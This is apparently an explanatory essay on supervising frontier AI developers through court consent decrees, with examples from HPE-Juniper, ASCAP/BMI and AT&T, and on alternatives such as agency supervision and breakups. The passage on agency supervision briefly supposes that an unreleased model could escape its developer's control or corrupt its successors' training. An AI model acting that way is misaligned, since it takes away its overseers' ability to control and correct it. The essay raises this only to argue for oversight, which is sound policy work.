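# Long-running consent decrees as a model for supervising frontier AI developers

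## What a consent decree is and how a court supervises one

A consent decree is a settlement between a government and a defendant that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. American courts have used such decrees to supervise dominant firms for years, sometimes decades, including the telephone company AT&T, the music licensing societies ASCAP and BMI, and Microsoft. That history is relevant to whether supervision by a judge with lasting power over a case would work better than rules written once for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

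In one-off regulation, a statute or a single order fixes a firm's duties, and changing them takes a new law or a new case. Under standing supervision, the judge keeps the case, hears disputes about compliance and can alter the terms when circumstances change. Standing supervision is appealing for AI because models change so quickly. It also gives one judge, usually without technical training, and the officials who negotiate with the firm a good deal of power over an industry.

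A consent decree is part contract and part court order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Consent Decree Fairness Act (S. 489/H.R. 1229)* (2005), it differs from a litigated judgment, which a court imposes on a defendant that has lost at trial, only because it comes from negotiation. A judge can enter a decree before hearing any evidence, and the defendant need not admit liability.

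A consent decree can be much more detailed than the statute it enforces, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004) shows. Private plaintiffs can obtain decrees too, and in this case mothers in Texas had sued state officials over health screening for poor children. The officials agreed to a decree of about 80 pages. The federal statute required states in general terms to provide screening, but the decree went as far as requiring toll-free telephone lines whose staff would help families arrange transport to appointments. When the mothers returned to court to enforce the decree, Texas argued that a judge could act only on a breach of the statute itself. The justices unanimously disagreed, writing that federal courts "are not reduced to approving consent decrees and hoping for compliance." They also repeated that a federal decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction,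 stay within the general scope of the case that the plaintiff pleaded, and further the aims of the law behind the complaint.

### From complaint to court order

A decree starts with a lawsuit. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces one case from beginning to end in unusual detail. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. They were the second and third largest American sellers of wireless networks for large organisations, and the Justice Department sued a year later to stop the merger. On 27 June 2025, less than two weeks before trial, the parties filed a settlement. Under its terms, HPE would sell Instant On, a networking business aimed mainly at smaller customers, and license the source code of Juniper's AI software for managing networks to another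 company.

The sale is a structural remedy, which changes who owns what, while the licence is a behavioural remedy, which governs how a firm must act. The court noted that antitrust enforcers in the last three administrations have generally preferred structural remedies and have complained that behavioural ones resemble regulation and are hard to administer. Most terms anyone would want in a decree over an AI developer, such as testing, reporting or access for outsiders, are behavioural.

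Negotiations normally follow the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Manual* (2014). Staff bargain from a draft that their superiors have approved, and the head of the division gives final approval. The government also writes a competitive impact statement, which publicly explains the case and the remedy, and defence lawyers may not see it before it is filed. In HPE's case, the division's staff rejected the licence as inadequate and asked HPE to sell a much larger part of Juniper. HPE, which had hired lobbyists with connections to the administration, then appealed to the department's chief of staff and acting associate attorney general, and settled with them instead. An HPE executive sent the department a draft of the competitive impact statement. A division official later testified that the department made no significant changes to it except to delete a promise on prices.

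Congress had passed a law with this kind of dealing in mind. In 1971 the Nixon administration let the conglomerate ITT acquire an insurance company in return for selling some smaller subsidiaries, and accusations followed that ITT had offered to help finance the Republican convention. The Tunney Act of 1974 was the response. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), lays down a procedure for every civil antitrust settlement that the federal government proposes to a court:

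- The government files the proposed decree and publishes it at least 60 days before it can take effect, together with the competitive impact statement. The statement must describe the alternatives that the government "actually considered".
- Within ten days of the filing, the defendant discloses its contacts with federal officials about the settlement. Talks between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department are exempt.
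- Anyone may comment in writing, and the government must publish a response.
- The judge decides whether entering the decree is in the public interest, weighing among other things its effect on competition, its enforcement and modification terms, its duration and any ambiguity.

The judge may call witnesses, appoint experts and let outsiders take part, but need not hold a hearing. In 2004 Congress amended the Act to reject the idea that judges may refuse only a decree that would make a "mockery of the judicial function".

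In practice the review is light. Most proposed decrees draw no comments, and outright refusals are extremely rare, according to the Georgetown law professor Dale Collins in *The Consent Decree Approval Process* (2026). Judges usually sign an interim order within two or three days of the filing. The department then lets the companies merge, often months before the review ends.

HPE's case got far more scrutiny than that, because twelve states and the District of Columbia joined it and spent almost three months gathering evidence. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found two breaches of the Act. HPE had not disclosed contacts with officials at the CIA, the Defense Department and elsewhere. The government had named a full trial as the only alternative it considered, although it had also weighed larger divestitures, a price freeze and a pledge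 by HPE to invest in the United States. The remedy also looked weak, since the states' expert put Instant On's share of the relevant market at 0.1 percent. Pitts still approved the decree on 12 August 2026. He reasoned that the breaches had done no lasting harm because the states' work had brought out the missing facts. He also thought it wrong to compare the decree with a blocked merger, because if he refused it, the government might lose at trial or drop the case, which a judge has no power to prevent, and the merger would then go ahead with no conditions.

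In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, complained of a settlement approved "under duress". Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) questioned whether the Act still has any force. That seems too strong, since the public learned how the settlement came about only through the review the Act requires. But the review did little to guard against weak terms. A judge can supervise a case only if the plaintiff is willing to bring it and keep it in court.

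Judges also differ on how far the review extends. The U.S. Department of Justice cites rulings from Washington, D.C., to argue that a court should look only at the violations in the complaint, unless the government has drafted it absurdly narrowly. Pitts followed the appeals court for the western states, which allows a somewhat wider review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a federal case against one of them could well come under the wider rule.

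States can obtain their own consent decrees, and the Tunney Act does not cover those. In September 2026 a federal judge approved one between Paramount and twelve states that had sued over its $81 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. The Justice Department had already cleared the deal. The judge called the decree a "fair, reasonable, and good faith approach" to the harms alleged (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*). Many critics of the takeover thought the decree's terms were too weak.

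### Supervision after entry

Once the judge signs the decree, the firm has to show that it is complying. HPE must send the government monthly affidavits, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If HPE fails to sell Instant On promptly, a trustee chosen by the government and approved by the court takes over the sale and reports monthly to both. Other decrees provide for a monitor, an outside person or body paid to check compliance. A technical committee is a monitor made up of technical experts with access to the firm's systems and staff.

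Disputes over a consent decree go back to the court that entered it. The HPE decree, like nearly all consent decrees, contains a clause in which the court "retains jurisdiction" to interpret the terms, modify them and punish violations. If the government suspects a breach, it can therefore ask the judge to hold the firm in contempt, without starting a new lawsuit. A contempt finding means that the firm disobeyed a court order, and it allows the judge to impose fines and other sanctions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Policy by the Antitrust Division* (1984) promised periodic inquiries into compliance, and civil or criminal contempt proceedings if they found violations.

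Proving contempt used to require "clear and convincing" evidence. Newer federal antitrust decrees require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a violation is more likely than not, as CCBJ's *DOJ Toughens Antitrust Consent Decree Enforcement* explains. The company bound by the decree also pays the government's costs when enforcement succeeds. The law firm Jones Day writes in *DOJ Toughens Antitrust Consent Decree Enforcement* (2018) that the Justice Department can now extend a decree's term or end it early by giving notice.

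A court can modify a consent decree with the parties' agreement or over one party's objection. The basic rule in federal courts, Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lets a party ask for relief when continuing to apply a judgment is "no longer equitable." The U.S. Supreme Court describes the test as flexible and dependent on a significant change in facts or law. If the party asking shows good reason, the judge should make the necessary changes. Otherwise, the decree stands. The test developed in cases about public institutions such as jails. Courts have since applied it elsewhere, though some are more reluctant to modify agreements between private companies, according to LexisNexis' *Enforcing Settlements and Consent Decrees*.

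Most federal antitrust decrees now expire after ten years, the standard term in the department's manual and the one in HPE's case. Older decrees often had no end date. Congress can also end a decree's future effect, as it did for three decrees in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

### How a decree differs from other instruments

A government that wants to bind a technology company has other instruments available, and people often use the names loosely.

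| | Consent decree | Litigated judgment | FTC consent order | Memorandum of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A court, on terms the parties negotiated | A court, after the defendant loses at trial | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on terms negotiated with the firm | The parties alone |
| Who enforces it | The same court, usually at the government's request | The same court, usually at the government's request | The FTC, by going to a federal court | A party that brings a new lawsuit |
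| What a breach costs | Contempt: fines and other sanctions | Contempt: fines and other sanctions | Civil penalties, and contempt if the firm then defies a court's injunction | Whatever the new lawsuit yields, if the terms are binding |
| How it ends | On its expiry date, by court order or by Act of Congress | On its expiry date, by court order, on appeal or by Act of Congress | On its expiry date, by default after 20 years, or by FTC decision | As its own terms provide |

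A court can impose the same supervision as a decree through a litigated judgment, without the defendant's agreement. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that a Virginia judge in one of the government's cases against Google ordered the company to open up its advertising technology but refused to break it up.

FTC orders last longer than most modern decrees, but no judge reviews them at the start. Collins explains that the agency takes public comments for 30 days and then makes the order final itself. *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree* (Bridegan and Karman, 2026) describes privacy and security orders that require outside assessments every two years, with independent testing, and compliance reports that a senior officer signs under penalty of perjury. Bridegan and Karman advise companies on such orders and write from the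 companies' perspective. FTC orders have lasted 20 years by default since 1995, and the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has told staff to reconsider that default.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California is a memorandum of understanding, which is not backed by a court. If a company breaks an ordinary settlement, the other side has to file a new case and, as vLex's *Consent Decree* puts it, go "to the end of the line".

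### Rate courts and dominant intermediaries

Some decrees provide for a rate court, which sets a licence fee when a dominant licensor and a customer cannot agree on one. The best-known examples supervise ASCAP and BMI, which license the public performance of songs on behalf of songwriters and publishers. A radio station asks for a licence, the society quotes a fee, and if talks fail, either side can ask the judge to set one. The station may play the music in the meantime at an interim fee, which is later adjusted to match the judge's final figure. ASCAP's decree of 1941 gained this procedure in 1950. Supervised firms sometimes want the court involved. BMI asked for its own rate court in 1994, partly to keep royalties flowing during disputes and partly to escape repeated antitrust suits over fee negotiations.

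Such firms tend to end up under decrees because what makes them useful also makes them powerful. One blanket licence from ASCAP or BMI covers millions of songs and saves a station from bargaining with each songwriter. Each society also holds close to 45 percent of the American market, according to *De-Regulating the Songwriting Business* (Mossoff, Osenga and colleagues, 2019), so a station can hardly do without either. Breaking up the societies would destroy that convenience, while leaving them alone would expose their customers to their market power. The telephone network posed a similar problem, since anyone selling long-distance calls had to reach customers through AT&T's local lines. A decree can leave a network or a catalogue intact and regulate the terms on which others use it. Mossoff and colleagues, who want the music decrees ended, object that this leaves pricing to judges with life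 tenure and no particular knowledge of the industry.

Frontier AI developers resemble these intermediaries in part. Many businesses build their products on a few companies' models, and each developer decides who gets access, at what price and on what conditions, sometimes while competing with its own customers. It also knows far more about its systems than any outsider does. But no developer has the kind of monopoly AT&T once had. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others sell rival models, so a customer refused by one can usually go to another, which weakens the case for having a judge set prices. A decree also binds only the firm that signed it, so its competitors would remain unsupervised until someone sued them too. The harms differ as well. A radio station that has overpaid gets a refund when the judge sets the final fee, but no later order can reverse a death or a large cyberattack, and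 the victims may never have been the developer's customers. Under *Frew*, a federal decree must also stay within the general scope of the case pleaded, so a complaint about monopoly would give a court little basis for ordering safety tests. A government that wanted those tests would first need a law bearing on safety that it could allege the developer had broken.

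## The main positions on supervising AI developers through a court

A government with good legal grounds to sue a frontier AI developer would still have to decide what it wanted from the case. It could seek a decree and remain in court with the company for years, or it could ask Congress for an expert agency that monitors developers continuously, as examiners monitor large banks. Some people would rather break up a powerful company than supervise it, and others would limit the law to a few clear prohibitions. Most of the leading work on these questions is about monopolies, banks, prisons or schools, so applying its arguments to AI takes some care.

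### Standing supervision by a court

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out proposal for placing frontier AI developers under consent decrees. The case for it is inferred from older writing about courts, the best known of which is Abram Chayes's *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). Chayes argued that federal judges no longer did what the textbooks described. In the traditional lawsuit, two private parties dispute a past event, the loser pays, and the court's work ends with the judgment. In the newer kind Chayes described, the plaintiff objects to how a school system, a prison or a company operates, and the parties negotiate a decree to govern its future behaviour. Such a decree "prolongs and deepens, rather than terminates, the court's involvement with the dispute." His examples ranged from school desegregation to the ASCAP decree.

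Chayes thought that an order of this kind constrains a defendant much more than the prospect of damages. It applies as soon as the judge issues it, and disobeying it is contempt even if the judge was wrong to issue it. This would matter a good deal for an AI developer, because a claim for damages comes after a model has done harm, whereas a decree could forbid the company to release a model until it had run certain tests. The terms could also refer to the company's own models, testing procedures and safety staff, which a statute covering every developer could hardly do, and the judge could update them without a new law.

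A consent decree can require more of a defendant than a court could order after a trial. In *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976), which Chayes discussed, a federal judge found that police brutality in Philadelphia was not rare and ordered the city to draft a better procedure for citizens' complaints. The Supreme Court accepted for the sake of argument that 19 incidents had violated the Constitution, but it struck down the order because nothing showed that the officials in charge had encouraged or condoned them. A defendant who has agreed to a decree seldom has reason to appeal. The Open Markets Institute (2018), an anti-monopoly group that generally distrusts decrees, quotes a 1940 monograph written for a federal inquiry into economic concentration. The monograph praised decrees because they can "probe into matters which the prosecution could never prove." A decree over an AI developer could similarly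 cover practices that the government suspected but could not prove at trial, as long as it stayed within the general scope of the complaint.

Chayes also considered judges better suited to this work than their critics allowed. Professional tradition insulates them from narrow political pressure, and they must respond to people with grievances, whom a legislature or agency can ignore. Each side has strong reasons to produce evidence, and the judge can appoint experts to assess it. He also saw less danger of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firm it oversees, or another private interest, instead of the public. Federal judges hear many kinds of cases, which reach them more or less at random, so they do not depend on any one industry. This argument is weaker when a decree keeps the same judge and company together for decades. Chayes noted that courts often ask defendants to help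 draft the decree because nobody else may have the necessary technical knowledge, as would very likely be the case with an AI company.

Nearly thirty years later, Sabel and Simon (2004) returned to the argument in *Destabilization Rights*, with far more experience of such cases to draw on. Critics had by then complained that courts lacked the information to reorganise large institutions. They had also pointed out that a judge can give orders to the head of a prison system but has little control over what guards do, and none over other institutions that contribute to the problem. Sabel and Simon replied that decrees had changed. Early ones tried to put every instruction into a single document that was hard to alter, but many later ones set general goals and let the institution decide how to reach them. The institution then measures its results, compares them with those of similar institutions,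 and regularly revises the rules with the people they affect. The judge does not need to know the best way to run a prison, because ruling that present conditions are unlawful and cannot continue unsettles everyone's expectations and pushes them to negotiate.

Sabel and Simon call the underlying claim a "destabilization right", a term they took from the legal theorist Roberto Unger. It is a right to unsettle a public institution that fails to meet minimum standards and that ordinary politics is largely unable to correct.

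Sabel and Simon illustrate the process with housing in New Jersey. In 1975 the state's highest court ruled that towns could not use zoning to shut out housing for people on low and moderate incomes, but it left the details open, and many towns resisted. In 1983 the court assigned all such disputes to three judges. When a civil rights group sued 23 towns, one of them told the planning experts on every side to agree on a formula for each town's fair share of housing. The formula became the basis for later decisions statewide, and in 1985 the legislature created an agency to take over most of the supervision. Sabel and Simon describe the outcome as plausibly a "marginal success", since the state gained affordable housing but its suburbs did not become noticeably more integrated. The case is still encouraging for anyone who would use courts to govern AI, because the judges got a workable standard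 from experts where none existed, and then handed over most of the supervision.

A decree of this sort for AI might require a developer to prevent its models from giving serious help with cyberattacks. The company would propose the tests and publish its results beside those of its rivals, and the parties would revisit the terms with each major new model. It is less clear whether such a company would meet Sabel and Simon's two conditions. Courts took their minimum standards for prisons and schools largely from professional bodies, such as the American Correctional Association, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure the safety of an AI model. The second condition concerns public institutions, which face no competitors. Sabel and Simon think antitrust law plays a comparable role for private firms that have sheltered themselves from competition. Frontier AI developers compete intensely,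 but competition does little to protect people who are harmed by a model and are not customers of any developer. Protecting them is probably the best reason to extend the idea to these companies.

Neither work offers firm evidence that supervision succeeds. Chayes called his article a set of preliminary hypotheses and conceded that some celebrated attempts to manage state institutions might prove to be failures. Sabel and Simon wrote that their own claims "remain as inconclusive as Chayes's." They also accepted that flexible decrees are not always best, and that a flat prohibition often works well when bad practices are few and easy to describe, as with torture in the prisons of some southern states. They cited the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild, who found that school desegregation in northern cities went best where courts ordered specific measures quickly, and that consultation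 slowed it in Boston. If an AI developer were doing something plainly dangerous, a long negotiation about goals and measurements could be the wrong response.

### Continuous supervision by an expert agency

A court usually learns of a problem when somebody brings it a dispute, whereas bank examiners and nuclear inspectors look for problems. In *Regulatory Monitors*, Van Loo (2019) studied such officials at all 19 large federal regulators and concluded that they are at the core of modern administrative power. Van Loo is a law professor who helped set up one of these regulators, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The officials are government employees, unlike the outside monitor a court may appoint under a decree. They differ from the agencies' lawyers because they regularly collect private information from companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

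These officials can do much more than read reports. Inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency can enter private premises without suspecting a violation if the visit is part of a neutral plan, and offshore inspectors can order a company to stop drilling immediately. Some officials ask a firm to change its internal procedures even when it has not clearly broken the law, for example because its complaint reviews seem likely to miss future violations. They can also inspect an uncooperative company more often, which burdens the company. Van Loo argues that such officials suit an era when companies have large compliance departments, because gathering information is less adversarial than suing.

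Peter Wills argued for applying this approach to AI in a 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*. Wills would let supervisors block or delay the release of a model, order changes to it, or require the company to withdraw it. Others have since described how supervisors might continuously monitor a single developer. They draw on banking, where in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. AI supervisors could read logs of what models produce, including the reasoning some models write out before answering. They could test versions without the usual safeguards and, as the science improves, examine a model's internal workings. They would also meet regularly with staff at every level and ask how the company became comfortable with a particular decision.

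Supporters give three reasons why AI needs this much attention. A company that knows exactly what it must report can arrange its affairs to look good in the report, which is harder when an official may ask for anything. AI companies are also so complicated that an outsider would need years to understand one properly. The most persuasive reason is timing. Developers concentrate their safety testing around the release of new models, but some of the worst risks could arise earlier, while a company uses an unreleased model in its own research. The model might escape the company's control or corrupt the training of its successors, or someone might steal it. A court that heard about this months later could do little. A decree could in principle give a technical committee the same access as such an official, but only after a lawsuit.

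Supervision on this scale is expensive, but the cost matters less when only a few American companies work at the frontier. An agency could also recover the cost through fees, as financial regulators commonly do.

The largest obstacle is that Congress would have to pass a law, whereas a government can seek a decree under existing laws. Van Loo's history suggests that Congress often waits for a disaster before it acts. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed filthy meatpacking plants in 1906, lawmakers sent in federal inspectors. Congress created the consumer finance bureau after the mortgage crisis of 2008, and the number of offshore inspectors doubled after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

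Agency supervision also has an accountability problem. According to Van Loo, the public can seldom see what examiners and inspectors decide, courts often cannot review their decisions, and the main statute on agency procedure explicitly excludes them. A president or an agency head can therefore expand or dismantle this work fairly easily. A decree is more accountable because its text is public and a judge normally has to approve changes. But this advantage is limited, because a new administration can stop enforcing a decree or, under some recent ones, end it early.

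Supporters of AI supervision concede that it makes capture more likely than standard rules would. Supervisors have wide discretion, work largely in secret, spend years with the same people and may hope for a better-paid job at the company. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a firm they have supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Most of these have no equivalent in a decree, where the judge normally stays with the case.

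*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from civil claims over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Like a consent decree, the scheme requires the company's agreement, but it offers protection from future lawsuits instead of ending a current one. A developer that was not worried about such lawsuits would have no strong reason to join.

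### Structural remedies

An order that governs only a company's conduct leaves it with the same power and the same reasons to use it. Sandeep Vaheesan, a lawyer at the Open Markets Institute, argues that judges should remove that power. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticises two judges who found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and advertising technology but let the company keep its "dangerous competitive weapons." Vaheesan notes that the Supreme Court has called divestiture the most effective antitrust remedy and has said that hardship to the defendant is no reason to withhold relief that would work. The institute had filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

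Makan Delrahim, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division during the first Trump administration, reached a similar view from a preference for small government. In a November 2017 speech (*Assistant Attorney General Makan Delrahim Delivers Keynote Address*), he called behavioural conditions on mergers "fundamentally regulatory" and promised to reduce the number of long-term decrees. "Antitrust is law enforcement, it's not regulation," he said, as the National Law Review reported. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling (2018), his practical objections were that behavioural remedies require a company to act against its own profit interest, need more monitoring than structural ones, and have been hard for the department to enforce. Delrahim borrowed part of this argument from the economist John Kwoka and Diana Moss of the American Antitrust Institute, who had called it "paradoxical"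 to allow a merger and then require the merged firm to ignore the incentives the merger had created.

The Justice Department allowed Ticketmaster to merge with the concert promoter Live Nation in 2010 under a decree that prohibited the new company from retaliating against venues that considered a rival ticket seller. The Open Markets Institute reported in 2018 that Ticketmaster still sold tickets for 80 of the country's top 100 arenas and that Live Nation allegedly pressed venues to use it. The institute called the clause "often toothless", because proving retaliation means proving a motive, and the department usually cannot see how executives reach their decisions. An AI developer that cut off a customer with a competing product could likewise cite safety or a shortage of computing power, and an outsider would struggle to show that this was not the real reason.

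The institute also made broader complaints to the Justice Department. It said that officials who check old decrees have less time for new cases, and that companies lobby for terms they can easily avoid, then follow the letter of a decree while defeating its purpose. A firm that may not raise prices, for instance, can reduce quality. In a 1995 case, the Federal Trade Commission let the drug company Eli Lilly buy a firm that negotiated drug prices for health plans. The order required a barrier between the two businesses so that Lilly could not see its rivals' prices, and the commission relied largely on other companies to report violations. Three years later, Lilly sold the firm to a pharmacy chain. The conditions apparently did not apply to the chain, even though the new combination raised related problems.

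Forced sales can fail too, as the institute's own examples show. In 2013 the car rental company Hertz had to sell its subsidiary Advantage to buy a competitor. Advantage went bankrupt four months later, and Hertz ended up with some of the cars. In 2015 Albertsons and Safeway sold 146 supermarkets to Haggen, a small chain, so they could merge. Haggen was bankrupt within months, and Albertsons took back dozens of the stores. The institute concludes that the government should block harmful mergers outright and break up monopolies. It would keep decrees for a few situations, mainly in network industries, where a duty to treat customers equally or to license a technology can open a closed market. This exception might cover an AI developer whose models many other businesses depend on.

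A structural remedy for a frontier AI developer could mean separating the business that builds models from a cloud or software business that competes with its customers. That would remove one reason to give those customers bad terms, but it would do much less for safety. If a developer were split in two, each new company could still release a dangerous model, and competition between them might lead them to test less. A breakup is therefore a serious alternative to a decree about market power, but a decree about dangerous models would need to control some of a company's conduct, whatever its size.

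### Few, clear and limited rules

Richard Epstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejected both long supervision and most break-ups. In *Structural Remedies in Section 2 Cases*, his 2007 testimony on the antitrust law on monopolies, he argued that a remedy should fit the violation closely and should not forbid practices that are legal in themselves. He thought orders about conduct should usually last five years or less, and that courts should break up a company only in extraordinary circumstances. His main reason was that a decree burdens one firm with restrictions its competitors don't face, and that this burden grows as the market changes.

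The testimony drew on a book in which Epstein examined five antitrust decrees. One, from the early 1920s, barred the large meatpacking companies from wholesale and retail markets in which they had no monopoly. Chain stores supported it because it spared them new competitors. Years later it still restricted the companies' acquisitions, even those unrelated to the original violation, and the companies found that a court would not readily accept changed circumstances as a reason to release them. Epstein thought it an open question whether the ASCAP and BMI decrees, constantly litigated since 1941, had been worth the cost. He faulted the judge in the AT&T case for imposing an ideal structure on an industry whose technology was changing fast. He preferred the Microsoft decree, which required the company to let other firms' products connect with its own but did not break it up. Epstein disclosed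 that Microsoft helped pay for the book, which is a reason for caution about his comparison but does not change the facts of the meatpacking case.

Epstein's concern about competitors applies strongly to AI. Strict terms for one developer could send its customers to rivals with weaker safeguards, including foreign ones that an American court cannot easily reach. His five-year limit fits AI less well because developers release several generations of models in that time, so even a short decree would need either very general terms or frequent changes.

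Law professors Ross Sandler and David Schoenbrod object to long decrees on democratic grounds. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary of their book, *Democracy by Decree*, they argue that lawyers and judges have taken control of schools, welfare agencies and other public services away from elected officials. By their account, a small group of lawyers and officials negotiates the decree and keeps meeting in private to administer it. When some of its original ideas prove unworkable, the officials ask the plaintiffs' lawyers to agree to changes, and the lawyers demand new requirements in return, so the decree grows. The Claremont Review of Books adds in its review that higher courts rarely get to correct these arrangements, because a settlement replaces a ruling that someone could appeal.

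Such a decree also binds officials who were not in office when the city signed it, so voters cannot change the policy by electing somebody else. According to the Manhattan Institute, Sandler and Schoenbrod want every decree against a city to have an end date. In *Sir, Yes, Sir!* (2003), the constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet called their book "deeply confused." Sabel and Simon found that officials often agreed with the complaint and sometimes welcomed the case. The head of the Arkansas prisons encouraged a challenge to the prisons he ran, and a lawyer for the Texas prison system said that some conditions were worse than the prisoners had alleged. These findings make decrees look less like judges imposing their will on reluctant officials. They do not answer the objection about democracy, because an official who welcomes a decree may be using it to obtain money or powers that the legislature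 has refused.

A private company has no voters, so part of this argument does not apply to AI. But a decree could still let one attorney general and one company settle questions that affect the whole public, such as which risks are acceptable and who may use the most capable models. Chayes answered that when a case rests on a statute, the legislature can always correct the courts by changing the statute, but admitted that it seldom does. Someone persuaded by Epstein, Sandler and Schoenbrod would probably want legislators to forbid a few clearly defined practices for every developer and leave courts to punish violations. Such rules would be more legitimate and easier to understand than a decree, but legislators would have to know in advance which practices to forbid.

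### The questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power an unelected judge should have. Much of it is about facts, and the history of American consent decrees provides evidence about them.

- Can courts change a decree as fast as the technology changes? Sabel and Simon's work suggests that they can if the terms are provisional from the start. Epstein expects judges to hold on to an outdated picture of the industry. The evidence to look for is how long courts took to revise important terms, and whether they did so before the terms caused harm.
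- Can a judge set fair prices and terms of access? The Open Markets Institute would accept some duties to license technology and treat customers equally, while Epstein doubts that policing the music societies has paid off.
- Can a court learn enough about what happens inside a technology company? Chayes relied on opposing parties and appointed experts. Supporters of an agency think that only permanent staff with open-ended access can understand a frontier developer, and a technical committee under a decree would have to come close to that.
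- Do decrees change what companies do, or mainly what they write down? Vaheesan and Delrahim both doubt that an order can overcome a strong commercial incentive. A useful test would compare conduct before and after a decree, because reports of compliance can improve while the conduct stays the same.
- Who is most likely to capture the overseer? Chayes thought judges fairly safe, but a decree also depends on government lawyers, monitors and the officials who decide whether to enforce it. Agency supervisors have closer contact with the company than a judge does, and a company's competitors may try to use either kind of oversight for their own benefit.
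- How far does the law allow a court to go? *Rizzo v. Goode* shows that judges may lose an order that reaches beyond the wrongdoing proved, and *Frew* ties even an agreed decree to the case that the plaintiff brought. For AI safety, much depends on which existing laws could support such a case.

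## Whether a court can keep up with technology: AT&T from 1956 to 1996

AT&T and its successors operated under consent decrees from 1956 to 1996. During that time the transistor, the computer and the mobile phone changed what a telephone network could do, so the case is the fullest test of whether a court can revise its orders as technology changes. The first decree lasted 26 years, until one from a second lawsuit replaced it. The second decree included a procedure for relaxing its terms, which the companies used constantly and came to consider hopelessly slow.

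### The 1956 decree

In 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which built on the work of AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories. Together they were known as the Bell System. The Justice Department had sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, divide it into three competing manufacturers, and require Bell to license its patents at reasonable royalties.

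The decree that settled the case on 24 January 1956 left the Bell System intact. It barred Bell from any business other than telecommunications and required it to license its patents to anyone who applied. Licences for existing patents were free, except to three large companies that already exchanged licences with Bell, and licences for later patents carried a reasonable royalty.

AT&T itself proposed much of the 1956 decree. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts the negotiations from the records of a congressional inquiry. AT&T got the case frozen in 1952, during the Korean War, with the support of the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research. After the Eisenhower administration took office, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In June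 1954 AT&T sent a list whose only major item was patent licensing. The defence secretary wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation." In December 1955 the Justice Department told AT&T that it was ready to accept a decree of the general kind the company had proposed.

Antitrust officials called the settlement a major victory. A House subcommittee investigated it for two years and in 1959 pronounced it "devoid of merit", because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier. Stanley Barnes, a judge who had earlier run the antitrust division, defended the settlement, arguing that confining Bell to a regulated market was enough to prevent excessive prices and let other suppliers in. Later events showed that the subcommittee had the stronger argument. Its complaint was much like the one the states made about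 HPE's settlement almost seventy years later, except that in 1956 there was no Tunney Act to expose the dealings before the judge signed.

### What happened when the patents opened

The licensing term made 7,820 patents freely available, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Watzinger and colleagues studied the decree's effect by comparing 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit began with about 70,000 patents from other owners, matched by year, technical field and number of citations before 1949. Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, so the researchers used citations by other companies to measure follow-on innovation.

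Bell's patents and the comparison patents drew almost equal numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents began to draw more in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over the first five years, the decree raised citations by 17 percent, or about 1,000 in total. Young and small companies and individual inventors produced more than two thirds of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, established firms. Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, and small firms were probably less able to bargain for good terms.

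The gain appeared only outside telecommunications. About 58 percent of the patents had their main use in other industries, where Bell sold nothing and the decree barred it from entering. The researchers found no increase in telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Free patents were of little use to telephone manufacturers because Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. The version that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 reached the same conclusion and found that the rise in innovation lasted.

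Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them and many useful inventions are never patented. But the two groups matched so closely before 1955 that the later gap is hard to explain without the decree. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, also credited the 1949 lawsuit with allowing the commercial semiconductor industry "to really get started".

The best-documented benefit of the 1956 decree came from requiring Bell to open its existing patents once, on a fixed date. This term needed very little supervision, and a statute could have required the same. A similar order to an AI developer might help companies in markets where the developer does not compete. It would probably do much less for a direct rival that still had to reach customers through the developer's own products.

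### The 1982 settlement

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* gives AT&T's account of the theory behind the case, that a company with a lawful monopoly breaks the law if it uses that monopoly to obstruct competition in a related market. AT&T's local lines were the monopoly, and long-distance service and equipment were the related markets.

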